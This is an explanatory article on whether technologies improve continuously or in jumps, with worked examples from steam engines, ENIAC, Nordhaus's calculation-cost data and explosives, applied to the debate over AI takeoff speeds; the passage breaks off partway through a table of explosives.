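# Continuous and discontinuous technological progress: when worse versions come before better ones

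## The claim that worse versions come first

Technological progress is continuous when each new version of a technology improves only a little on the best one before it, and discontinuous when a single advance equals many years of ordinary progress. Continuous progress is much more common. Most technologies start out crude, and engineers improve them step by step. Forecasters rely on this pattern whenever they extrapolate past trends. Since 2008, people have also disputed whether artificial intelligence will follow it, with very powerful AI arriving only after people have had time to use and study slightly weaker AI, or whether very powerful AI will arrive with little like it beforehand.

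The best-known statement of this claim is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. He expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI before the real thing, and he expected it to change the world almost as much. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued that if people can build something impressive at one moment, they could probably have built a less impressive version a little earlier that was still worth having.

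### Three claims in one

This sounds like a single claim, but it contains three, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. A worse version exists earlier.
2. The gap between the worse version and the better one is small.
3. The worse version is nearly as useful.

Suppose a cordless vacuum cleaner runs for 40 minutes on a charge, just long enough to clean its owner's flat. The claim that a worse version came first means that somebody had already built a cordless vacuum cleaner that ran for less than 40 minutes. The claim would be false if the first portable battery that could turn the motor at all ran it for 40 minutes.

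Now suppose there was an earlier machine that ran for either 36 minutes or four. In both cases a worse version came first, and a historian could truthfully write that cordless vacuum cleaners were nothing new. But only the 36-minute machine makes the gap small and would have led a buyer to expect 40 minutes soon.

A version can be close to the finished product in its engineering and still be much less useful. The 36-minute vacuum cleaner is nearly as useful as the 40-minute one, since its owner can clean the hallway the next day. But suppose a machine falls short in suction instead, and grit stays in a carpet until the air moves fast enough to lift it. A machine that reaches nine tenths of the necessary airspeed will leave nearly all the grit behind. The necessary airspeed is a *threshold*, a level below which a technology produces little or none of an effect and above which it produces much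 of it.

Christiano's observation that worse things are easier to make supports some of the three claims better than others. If a worse version is easier to make, it probably comes earlier, which is the claim of existence. The claim that the gap is small also requires difficulty to rise smoothly with quality, so that giving up a little quality always saves a little difficulty. Ease of making has no bearing on usefulness, which depends on what people want the thing for. Christiano did assert near-equal usefulness for AI, but as a further premise, and much of the later argument has been about that premise.

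When all three claims hold, even a product that spreads very quickly causes no large jump. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence for forecasting AI, gives the example of a new audio player in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a good player could in principle go onto a huge number of computers at once. But on each computer it replaces a player that is only slightly worse, and because everyone already has a passable one, people switch gradually. AI Impacts uses this example to answer the argument that AGI must cause a jump because anyone with one copy can make thousands. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one when a slightly worse program already runs on all the same machines.

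### Metrics, trends and jumps

Whether progress has jumped depends on what one measures. A *metric* is the quantity by which people judge a technology, such as speed, cost or, for the vacuum cleaner, minutes per charge. The *trend* is the past course of the metric's best value, extended into the future. A *discontinuity* is a single advance that puts the metric far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old pace would have produced the same improvement. In its example, the best rating in a ranking of chess programs rose in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of ordinary progress.

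The same machine can therefore jump on one metric and stay on trend for another. A vacuum cleaner with a surprisingly good new battery, for example, may cost exactly what everyone expected. One can also invent a metric on which almost any product jumps, such as hours of battery life per gram of green plastic, so AI Impacts limits its claim that large jumps are rare to natural and desirable metrics. There is also room to dispute how past progress would have continued, which AI Impacts says it decides by judgement.

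A jump differs from a *change of rate*, which is a lasting rise or fall in the speed of progress, with or without a jump. If battery life had been growing by two minutes a year and then starts growing by six, there may never be a model that surprises anyone, but a forecast based on the old rate will still be badly wrong within a few years.

A *precursor* is an earlier, worse version of a technology that does the same job or shares most of its design. A corded vacuum cleaner does the same job as a cordless one, so it limits how much the cordless one can improve people's lives. A small battery-powered crumb sweeper is no use on a carpet, but it shares most of the cordless vacuum's design, so an engineer could have seen from it that a full-sized version was coming. People who disagree about whether an invention "had precursors" often mean different kinds of precursor.

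### Fast progress without a jump

In everyday speech "sudden" covers both fast progress and discontinuous progress. Three made-up histories of the vacuum cleaner's battery life, in minutes per charge, pull them apart:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Accelerating | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 58 | 85 |
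| Jumping | 10 | 12 | 14 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 42 |

The steady curve is a straight line that gains two minutes a year. The jumping curve rises at the same rate except in year 3, when a new battery adds 20 minutes at once, as much as ten years of progress at the usual pace. The accelerating curve has no jump, but each year's gain is about 50% larger than the last, and by year 7 the machine runs twice as long as the one with the new battery.

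The accelerating curve gains 27 minutes in its final year, more than the jumping curve gained when it jumped. This is still not a discontinuity, because anyone who had noticed the acceleration and extended it would have forecast a gain of about 27 minutes. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the first two points would have been very surprised by the same batteries, so identifying a discontinuity depends on a judgement about how to extend the trend.

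Acceleration of this sort often comes from *feedback*, in which each improvement makes the next one quicker to achieve. The usual example is AI that helps to do AI research. AI Impacts notes that such a loop would not strictly produce a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but that if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it could hardly tell it from one. Alexander's later essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) opens with a comparison to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous from one millimetre to the next but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which early AI systems speed up AI research slightly and later ones do the great bulk of it. Alexander contrasts this with a world where one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level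 or past it, with nothing in between.

The vocabulary of the AI debate has made this harder to keep straight, because writers use different tests for whether a takeoff is slow or fast. *Takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Christiano goes by the order of events, and calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Alexander points out that world output now doubles about every 25 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be unlike anything in living memory. A six-year takeoff could be slow by Christiano's test but not by Bostrom's.

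"Slow" is also misleading because people who predict continuous progress expect AI to have larger effects sooner, before very powerful AI arrives. If the same very powerful AI arrived on the same date whether progress was smooth or sudden, AI would already have been changing the world for some years in the smooth case.

### Why first entries do not count

Every technology has a *first entry*, the jump that occurs when a metric goes from zero to a positive value because the first example of its kind exists. AI Impacts uses the example of the Xootr, a brand of kick scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. The usual measure of a jump is how many years of progress at the past rate it would take to match it. Since the past rate was zero, this jump was infinitely large. The same is true of the first cordless vacuum cleaner. Every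 metric that begins at zero has a first entry, so counting them all would make the interesting jumps hard to find, and AI Impacts deals with them separately.

A reasonable worry is that the rule leaves out first entries, and AGI would be one, so the rule may exclude exactly the jump that people fear. Some features of new inventions do start high. The first aeroplane did not go far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and no series of steadily widening aeroplanes led up to it. Perhaps a more important feature than width could also start high.

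AI Impacts answers that an important quality would nearly always show up in some broader metric that people were already tracking. If the first AGI had a wholly new talent that transformed the economy, it would also cause a jump in something familiar, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and the record of past jumps applies to that metric. Similarly, the first cordless vacuum cleaner was an infinite leap in the number of cordless machines, but it may have been no leap at all in the minutes it takes to clean a flat, a metric on which brooms and corded machines had competed for generations.

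The answer works as long as someone has checked the broad metric. AI Impacts says it may not have properly examined very broad metrics when unusual new technologies affected them. It would take the argument more seriously given a single example of a technology that started high on an interesting metric without affecting any older one.

### Where the question came from

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the speed of AI progress in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. In Alexander's telling, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over decades,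 with no single moment of industrialisation, while Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

Each man could cite history in support of his view, since farming and industry spread gradually but humans took over the planet very quickly on an evolutionary timescale. By 2013 Yudkowsky had concluded that the available analogies contradicted each other too much to settle the question.

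AI Impacts tried instead to collect the cases and measure them. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, its researcher Katja Grace (2015) announced a list of abrupt advances, starting with nuclear weapons. She wanted to know how large and how unexpected such advances had been, and whether they tended to follow a great insight, a newly discovered natural phenomenon or heavy upfront investment. The early entries got only a quick check. The work continued until at least 2019 with several contributors, according to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it had by then covered 37 technological trends.

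In February 2018, midway through that work, two essays set the terms of the later argument. In one, Christiano argued from how people make things. In the other, AI Impacts started from how rarely technologies had advanced in jumps, then examined the reasons people had given for expecting AGI to be an exception, including self-improvement, the gulf between humans and other apes, and the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts found none of these reasons convincing but considered the question open. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated it directly in 2021. By Alexander's account, Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so their positions are closer than the labels suggest.

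### Warning, and whether to trust a trend

Whether worse versions reliably come first determines which evidence is worth collecting for a forecast. A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach some level from its rate of progress and how far it has to go, or from how quickly automation replaces workers. Grace pointed out in 2015 that these indicators are much more informative if AI arrives through the continuation of existing processes than if it arrives abruptly. Extrapolating a trend depends mostly on the gaps between versions being small, because a long record of earlier versions is no help if the next one is ten times better than the last.

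The amount of warning depends more on usefulness. In Alexander's description, if slightly weaker AI has slightly weaker effects, people will see that something enormous is happening before AI becomes dangerous. They will have time to test systems a little below human level, and governments will have time to get involved. The drawback is that many companies and states will be pursuing different aims, and nobody will be able to direct them. After a jump, one group might have the only powerful system, and any safety method would have to be ready beforehand, without having been tested on anything similar. AI Impacts thinks a single party arguably needs a large discontinuity to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so how much effort that danger deserves depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

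Even if progress is smooth and there is plenty of warning, people may have little time to act on it. In the vacuum cleaner history where progress accelerates, battery life takes five years to rise from 10 minutes to 40, and two more to pass 80.

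## Why crude versions usually come first

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine, a crude machine for pumping water out of mines. According to Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology, a Newcomen engine could fill a small shed. It burned an enormous amount of fuel for the work it did, and it could only push back and forth, which suits a pump but not a grindstone. The best way to run an early factory with one was to pump water upstream and let it turn a wheel as it flowed back down. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains.

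The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* (1972) that most inventions are crude and inefficient when they first appear and badly suited to many of their eventual uses, so much of the work of inventing is still to come. AI Impacts also noticed that, among the advances it looked at, the first version almost always had very little practical value and improvement afterwards was quick. It had not checked rigorously whether this pattern holds more widely.

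At least four mechanisms could produce this pattern. They rest on different assumptions, so when one does not apply to a technology, the others still may.

### Looser requirements are easier to meet

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version is easier to work out. His claim is about how inventors search possible designs for one that is good enough. Every design that meets a strict requirement also meets a looser one, so the looser requirement can't be harder to satisfy, and usually many more designs satisfy it.

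Suppose the best cordless vacuum cleaner runs for 30 minutes, and the share of possible designs that can run for a given time halves with each extra minute. Engineers try designs at random until one reaches 31 minutes. That design has an even chance of also reaching 32 minutes, a one in 32 chance of reaching 36 and about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 41. Most new records will therefore beat the old one by a minute or two.

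If ten times as many firms try designs, they beat the best existing design ten times as often, but the improvements stay the same size. Competition therefore brings both the crude version and the good version sooner. It also makes the crude versions easier to see, because a firm with rivals has a reason to sell each improvement as it comes, while a single secretive developer could go through the same stages and show the public only the last.

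The steps are small in this example because the number of workable designs falls off gradually. If one kind of battery runs the motor for four minutes and the next kind runs it for 40, with nothing in between, the same search will produce a jump. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how often real technologies have gaps like this. An aeroplane that is much too slow can't take off, and Yudkowsky pointed out that none of the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower.

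Engineers use what they know to decide what to try. Usually this helps them improve an existing design one small change at a time. But a good theory can also point to a very different design that nobody would have reached by tinkering, and then the intermediate versions may never exist.

### Spending up to the value of the prize

Some technologies are worth much more above a threshold than just below it, so the benefit to users could leap when the technology crosses the threshold, even if engineers approach it gradually. AI Impacts argues that investment should prevent this leap, and illustrates the argument with an imaginary gun.

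Guns in the example currently fire at 100 metres per second. A gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers can charge a hundred times as much for it, so they will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to produce one. When they succeed, buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so the speed of guns may jump while the value buyers get for each pound spent hardly changes.

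Suppose an ordinary gun costs £10 and is worth £10 to its buyer, so the fast one is worth £1,000. Suppose also that the cost of making a fast gun halves every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 500 m/s gun | £4,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £500 | £250 |
| Fastest gun worth buying (m/s) | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Most value per pound spent | £1 | £1 | £1 | £2 | £4 |

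The fast gun becomes worth buying in year 2, when the best speed on the market rises fivefold. Value per pound stays the same that year because a buyer does equally well with either gun. It then doubles every year as the fast gun gets cheaper, so its growth rate changes without a jump in value.

Progress should therefore be smoothest on the measures people care about most directly, such as value for money, and rougher on technical ones such as speed. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and says it does not know how well supported the argument is. Its only example is nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

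The argument depends on manufacturers knowing that a 500 m/s gun is possible, and roughly what it would be worth, while it is still very expensive to make. Mine owners in Newcomen's day could at least tell what a dry mine was worth to them. If somebody instead stumbles on a way to make the gun for £20, value per pound goes from £1 to £50 at once. Manufacturers also need enough capital to pay for the attempt, and enough rivals that none of them can comfortably wait until the fast gun is cheap. The argument gives no reason to expect smooth progress on a measure that nobody is paying to improve.

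Yudkowsky questioned whether investors would have enough foresight about AI. He argued that there may well be a slightly worse AI beforehand, but it may not be the one whose exciting result persuades a company's board to put $100 million into a larger version. If large investment follows a striking success, it comes too late to make progress towards that success more gradual, although it may make later progress more gradual.

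### Learning from the units already made

Even a manufacturer with plenty of money and a clear goal may be unable to buy the good version straight away, because some of the necessary knowledge comes only from making the bad one. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The general form of this relationship is *Wright's law*:

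cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here cumulative output is the number of units all manufacturers have made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly costs fall. If the first cordless vacuum cleaner costs £1,000 to make and b is 0.322, the hundredth costs about £227 and the two-hundredth about £182. The cost falls by 20% between those two because output has doubled and 2^(−0.322) is 0.8. The next 20% fall takes another 200 machines, and the one after that takes 400.

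Suppose most households will pay only £50. On this curve the cost reaches £50 after about 11,000 machines. Making all of them costs about £810,000, and selling them at £50 each would bring in only £550,000. An investor willing to wait could cover the other £260,000, but often the money comes from early customers who want the machine badly enough to pay more for a worse one. So if the law holds, crude and expensive units come first because people have to make them to learn how to make cheap ones.

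Wright's law describes how costs fall as cumulative output rises, but this correlation alone does not show that experience causes the savings. Falling prices also raise sales, so output would rise as costs fell even if the savings came from research done elsewhere. The curve also applies to one kind of product. A new design may start at a different cost, which engineers can't predict from the old curve. A firm that can learn from simulations or private prototypes may not have to sell crude versions.

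### Somewhere for a poor machine to be useful

Newcomen's engine burned a lot of coal, which made it a bad bargain in most places. It found its early customers at coal mines, where fuel was cheap and drainage was valuable enough to justify the amount burned. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* notes that earlier studies by von Tunzelmann and Kanefsky had identified the price of coal as the critical factor in the use of steam engines, and sets out to test the effect of coal prices in different parts of the country.

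Over a very long period, later engineers removed faults that had been acceptable in the steam engine's earlier uses but not in new ones. James Watt added a separate condenser, where the steam could cool without chilling the main cylinder, and this greatly reduced the fuel the engine needed. He and other inventors also adapted it to produce smooth rotary motion, which made it much more useful in factories. Watt's engine was still too heavy for a locomotive, which became practical only after high-pressure steam allowed a smaller engine.

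In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, the management scholar Daniel Levinthal (1998) argued that the critical event in a technological revolution is usually the application of an existing technology to a new domain, where people judge it by different criteria. The technology itself need not change much at that moment. Levinthal borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, in which species change little for long periods and most change happens in short bursts as new species form.

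Levinthal's account helps explain why the same history can look gradual to an engineer and sudden to everyone else. A traveller who had never been near a mine could easily have taken the locomotive for a new invention, although people had been building steam engines for about a century. But the steam engine fits his account only partly, because the move to the railways needed a real change in the machine as well as a new place to use it.

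The historian George Basalla made a stronger claim for continuity in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact builds on something people had already made. Newcomen's engine clearly fits this claim, since pumps, pistons and cylinders all existed before it. But almost any invention would fit, so Basalla's argument is good evidence that precursors exist and much weaker evidence that their successors differ from them only slightly.

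A crude version may also exist for a long time without anyone finding a use for it. *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, cites Mensch's analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which 15 to 40 years typically passed between an invention and its introduction as an innovation. The essay adds that people ignore the overwhelming majority of inventions, so a complete history of technology would consist mostly of inventions that were never taken up. Someone who sees a crude machine therefore can't easily tell whether a better one will follow soon, or ever. This uncertainty is easy to miss in histories of successful inventions, because we can always look back and find the crude version that pointed the way.

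While a technology is confined to its niche, it can increase demand for what it later replaces. Railways carried goods long distances, but horses still had to haul them between the railway and the farm. An agricultural census of 1860, quoted by Roots of Progress, reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses".

### Jumps that average out

Products with many parts can improve smoothly even if none of the parts do. A vacuum cleaner might have ten components that cost £10 each. Each component stays the same for nine years out of ten and halves in price overnight in the other, and each does so in a different year. The price of the whole machine then falls by £5 a year, from £100 to £50 over ten years. A shopper sees a steady decline, while a motor manufacturer sees no change for most of a decade and then has to sell motors at half the price.

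Real components do not improve in such a regular sequence. If each component instead has a one in ten chance of halving in price in the first year, there is about one chance in three that nothing gets cheaper, and about one chance in 80 that four or more components do, saving at least £20. Progress with ten parts is therefore only roughly smooth. With a hundred parts at £1 each and the same odds, the first year's saving will almost certainly be between £2 and £8.

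Averaging works less well when one part matters too much. If the motor accounts for £70 of the £100, halving its price takes off £35 at once. Averaging also works badly when a single discovery, such as a new material, improves many components together, or when one bad component makes the whole machine useless. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damaged the soil, and savings in coal could not solve that problem. Powered tractors became common only in the early twentieth century, after inventors had developed the internal combustion engine, which gave much more power for its weight.

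The same averaging happens across whole economies. The economic historian Alexander Field noted in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (1994) that technology contributes to overall growth at a fairly stable rate, which hides very uneven progress in particular industries. An industry's methods may hardly change for decades or even centuries, until a breakthrough arrives with little warning. If Field is right, steady economic growth gives little reason to expect any given technology to improve steadily, though people sometimes cite it as one, because growth could be just as steady with jumps occurring throughout the economy.

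### Stopping once the record falls

It is less obvious that averaging over parts explains smooth progress in machine learning, where a few ideas have mattered a great deal. In *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the common expectation of smooth progress somewhat surprising, because one might expect each of these ideas to produce a spike.

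He proposed one answer in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare their systems. Greenblatt's example was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a technique called batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network as it trains. He considered it a relatively large advance, because removing it from current systems would make them much worse even after researchers had readjusted everything else. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. (An error here means that the right label was not among the system's five best guesses.)

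Greenblatt thought the researchers had probably stopped improving their system once it beat the record. A new record was enough for a good paper, so they had little reason to find out how much further the technique could go. Later researchers could then make the remaining gains in small steps. On this view, the curve is smooth partly because of when researchers chose to stop. He warned against assuming that AI progress would stay smooth if investment became very high and researchers had different incentives, for example if they gained more by pushing a technique as far as they could.

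The evidence for this is a single example, and Greenblatt named an apparent exception. Residual networks, which let signals skip some of a network's layers, seem to have beaten the previous record by a large margin. A reader also objected that error percentages are a poor guide near the top of the scale, since some of the photographs are probably mislabeled and no system can get those right. A small gain in the score might then reflect a larger gain in ability, whatever the researchers' motives were.

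The AI researcher Jason Wei described the opposite pattern in *Successful language model evals*, where he wrote that breakthroughs in AI often go together with a huge jump on some benchmark. Both men may be right about different benchmarks. A team with a big new idea can choose the test on which the idea looks most impressive, and still gain only a fraction of a percentage point on an old test where many others have competed for years.

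Greenblatt's readers disagreed about what his argument implied for AGI. One replied that these incentives add points to the curve between the big advances but do nothing to prevent a jump, so little can be inferred from them about the last steps before AGI. Another thought the incentives that would produce AGI were much like those behind past benchmarks, because he expected a great many people to be trying hard for even tiny improvements by then. He thought jumps were more common among the first few key innovations in a field than in a mature one. Early aeroplanes, for example, improved in leaps, while today's airliners improve modestly from year to year. If he is right, the likelihood of a jump to AGI depends a good deal on whether AI is already a mature technology.

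### Inventions without a worse version

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that most inventions, but not all, are small. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) he distinguished *microinventions*, which improve or adapt an existing technique, from *macroinventions*, radical new ideas without a clear precedent. He credited microinventions with most of the gains in productivity, and thought that they responded to prices and profits, much as the arguments from investment and learning suggest. He thought that macroinventions depended more on luck and individual insight, and that they were necessary because small improvements to any one technique eventually run out. Mokyr (1998) developed the comparison with biological evolution further and defended evolutionary models as a way to think about the causes of technological change.

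One of his examples of a macroinvention was the hot-air balloon. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers built a balloon that carried people, which no slightly worse aircraft had done before. They tested small models first, and sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel two months before the first free flight with people on board. So worse versions did come first, but only by about a year.

Newcomen's engine makes it harder to choose between Mokyr and Rosenberg because it supports both. It turned heat into useful mechanical work on a scale nobody had managed before, but it was still a crude machine, and its first customers judged it by the cost of raising water, which horses already did. The new idea raised the limit on what later engineers could achieve, but it did not have to improve performance suddenly. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect records of horse-driven pumps could have made a good estimate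 of the cost of draining a mine in 1720, but would have had no basis in those records for predicting the railways.

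## Early computers, explosives and robots

In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company compared how long a clerk took to add long columns of figures by hand and with one of its machines. Sums that took nine minutes by hand took a minute and a half on the machine. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) used this test and others to estimate how fast people calculate unaided, then traced the speed and cost of calculation from 1850 to 2006.

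For much of that time the machines were poor. The arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820, was as big as an upright piano. Insurance companies and scientists used it for long runs of arithmetic, but its makers had produced only about 500 by 1865. Nordhaus tried a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing one addition. Keyboard machines like the Burroughs were easier to use, and manufacturers made about 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920. Even so, they were not far ahead of older methods. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry raced the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the American took 120.

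Mechanical calculators fit all three parts of the claim about worse versions. Worse machines existed earlier, each improved only slightly on the one before, and a machine that added slightly faster saved slightly more of a clerk's time. The electronic computer fits the claim less well.

### A computer with 18,000 tubes

By 1946 engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had finished ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. It could do 5,000 additions of ten-digit numbers a second. By Nordhaus's estimate a person needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers, so ENIAC added at least 35,000 times as fast. It was roughly a thousand times as fast as the electromechanical machines of the time.

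The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Each combination of weapon and ammunition type needed its own table. According to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), the army's staff already used desk calculators and ran two mechanical analysers day and night. The first contract, in June 1943, was for $61,700, and the final cost was about $487,000.

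In most other ways ENIAC was crude. It weighed over 30 tons and could store only twenty numbers. Operators had to rearrange cables and switches to give it a new problem, and setup and checking took weeks. A clerk with a pencil could do a single sum much more quickly. ENIAC was useful for firing tables because they required the same calculation many times with slightly different numbers.

ENIAC had precursors of both kinds. The desk calculators and analysers did the same job, and a few earlier machines shared part of its design. ENIAC calculated with *vacuum tubes*, glass devices that switch an electric current without moving parts. WikiChip's *vacuum tube computer* lists the Atanasoff–Berry computer of 1940, with 300 tubes, and Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of 1943, with 1,600. The physicist John Mauchly, who proposed ENIAC, had seen Atanasoff's machine. He could not have learned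 from Colossus, because the British government kept it secret for decades.

This secrecy misled later historians too. The University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work* says that before ENIAC nobody tried to build a device that depended on hundreds of tubes. It is wrong about this, as Colossus shows, but it gives a good reason for people's reluctance. Tubes burned out often, and the more tubes a machine had, the sooner one would fail.

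### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a failure in one step makes failure in the others no more or less likely. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. The table gives this probability for tasks of three lengths:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
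| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A machine that gets 99% of its steps right fails nearly two thirds of the time on a task of 100 steps. If engineers make errors ten times rarer, it can do a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success. The length of task it can do also depends on the success rate required. At 99% per step, a machine has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. This is one reason AI researchers state a success rate when they give a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

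Someone who watched only the 1,000-step task would see almost no successes as per-step reliability rose from 90% to 99%. The next two improvements would raise the success rate to 37% and then 90%, although all three improvements cut the per-step error rate tenfold.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when someone can notice and correct a failed step. If a supervisor catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, a machine that is 99% reliable per step works as well as one that is 99.9% reliable, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The formula also underestimates success when failures share a cause, such as an overheated room, because they then tend to cluster in fewer runs, leaving more runs with no failures.

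For ENIAC, the steps are its vacuum tubes, which all have to keep working. Suppose a tube lasts 3,000 hours on average. A radio with five tubes will go about 600 hours between failures, but a machine with 18,000 will fail about every ten minutes. Its chance of finishing an hour-long calculation without a failure is about one in 400.

ENIAC did far better than this. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* reports that a tube failed roughly every day or two. With 18,000 tubes, one failure every two days is about one per tube per century. Its chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, achieved this largely by treating the tubes gently, running them well below their maximum voltage. The University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert* describes how he avoided using new tubes because he knew that tubes tend to fail early or late in their lives. He also designed the circuits so that each tube only had to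 be on or off, which worked even when its current had drifted.

The machine was still unreliable by later standards. The Ordnance Corps found that tube failures caused 90% of its interruptions, and that it ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week. But it added 35,000 times as fast as a person, so even working 60% of the week, it could do about 21,000 times as much adding as a person who never slept. Its failures also did little harm. The maintenance team eventually learned to find and replace a dead tube in 15 minutes, the operators could then run the calculation again, and gunners could wait for a table that people trusted.

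Later machines failed less often and lost less time when they did. Rich (1955), in *Analysis of Recent Performance Records for the Whirlwind Computer System*, counted 244 failures over 20 weeks on Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It ran for an average of 10.6 hours between failures and lost an average of 22.8 minutes to each one, so 96.5% of its operating time was usable. A survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory listed longer error-free runs and a falling cost per unit of useful output among the general trends in computing. ENIAC became too expensive to run beside its successors, and the army switched it off in October 1955.

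### A century and a half of cheaper calculation

In the table below, a speed of 1 is that of a person calculating with pencil and paper. The cost, in 2006 dollars, is for the work that person would do in a million seconds, or about 278 hours. Each row gives the median of the machines Nordhaus found for that period.

| Period | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
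| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 76 cents |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 3.4 cents |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.059 cents |
| 1980s | 150 million | 0.0047 cents |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 0.0000021 cents |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | 0.000000014 cents |

(Nordhaus's own table prints the cost for the 1950s as $76.40. The growth rates he derives from it only make sense if the figure is 76 cents, so the printed one is almost certainly a slip.)

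In the 1940s the median speed rose more than ninetyfold, but the cost of computing fell by a factor of just under four. The first electronic machines were very fast but also very expensive, so value for money improved much less than speed. This is roughly what AI Impacts' argument about investment predicts, since an army with an urgent need will pay for speed long before it is cheap. In the 1950s the cost fell by a factor of more than 30.

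The electronic computer brought a lasting increase in the rate at which calculation improved. Nordhaus found that before the Second World War it improved by around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. He puts the most likely date of the break at 1944, though the years on either side fit his data about as well. The cost of calculation then fell by about 31% a year until 1980 and by about 47% a year after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%.) A forecaster who extended the previous century's trend in 1939 would have been badly wrong by 1960, even though cruder computers came before better ones throughout.

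Nordhaus had to link several measures of speed, because early machines could only add and later ones could run whole programs. Linking them could have introduced a large error over such a long period. To check, he had a 2000s personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test and 410 billion times as fast by his index. The figures before 1945 are much less reliable, since estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. The medians also don't show the gaps between one machine and the next. They are good evidence that calculation became steadily cheaper over decades, but they don't rule out a large jump from a single computer.

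*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which takes newer kinds of chip and cloud computing into account, finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly and that the decline has slowed only since the mid-2010s.

### Stronger explosives and safer ones

The *relative effectiveness* of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Grace reports that chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, until nuclear weapons went far beyond it in 1945. That is an average rise of about 0.14% a year, which sounds like extremely slow and steady progress. The dates of the main explosives give a different impression:

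| Explosive | First made | Relative effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder | 9th century | about 0.5 |
| Guncotton | 1845 | about 1.1 |
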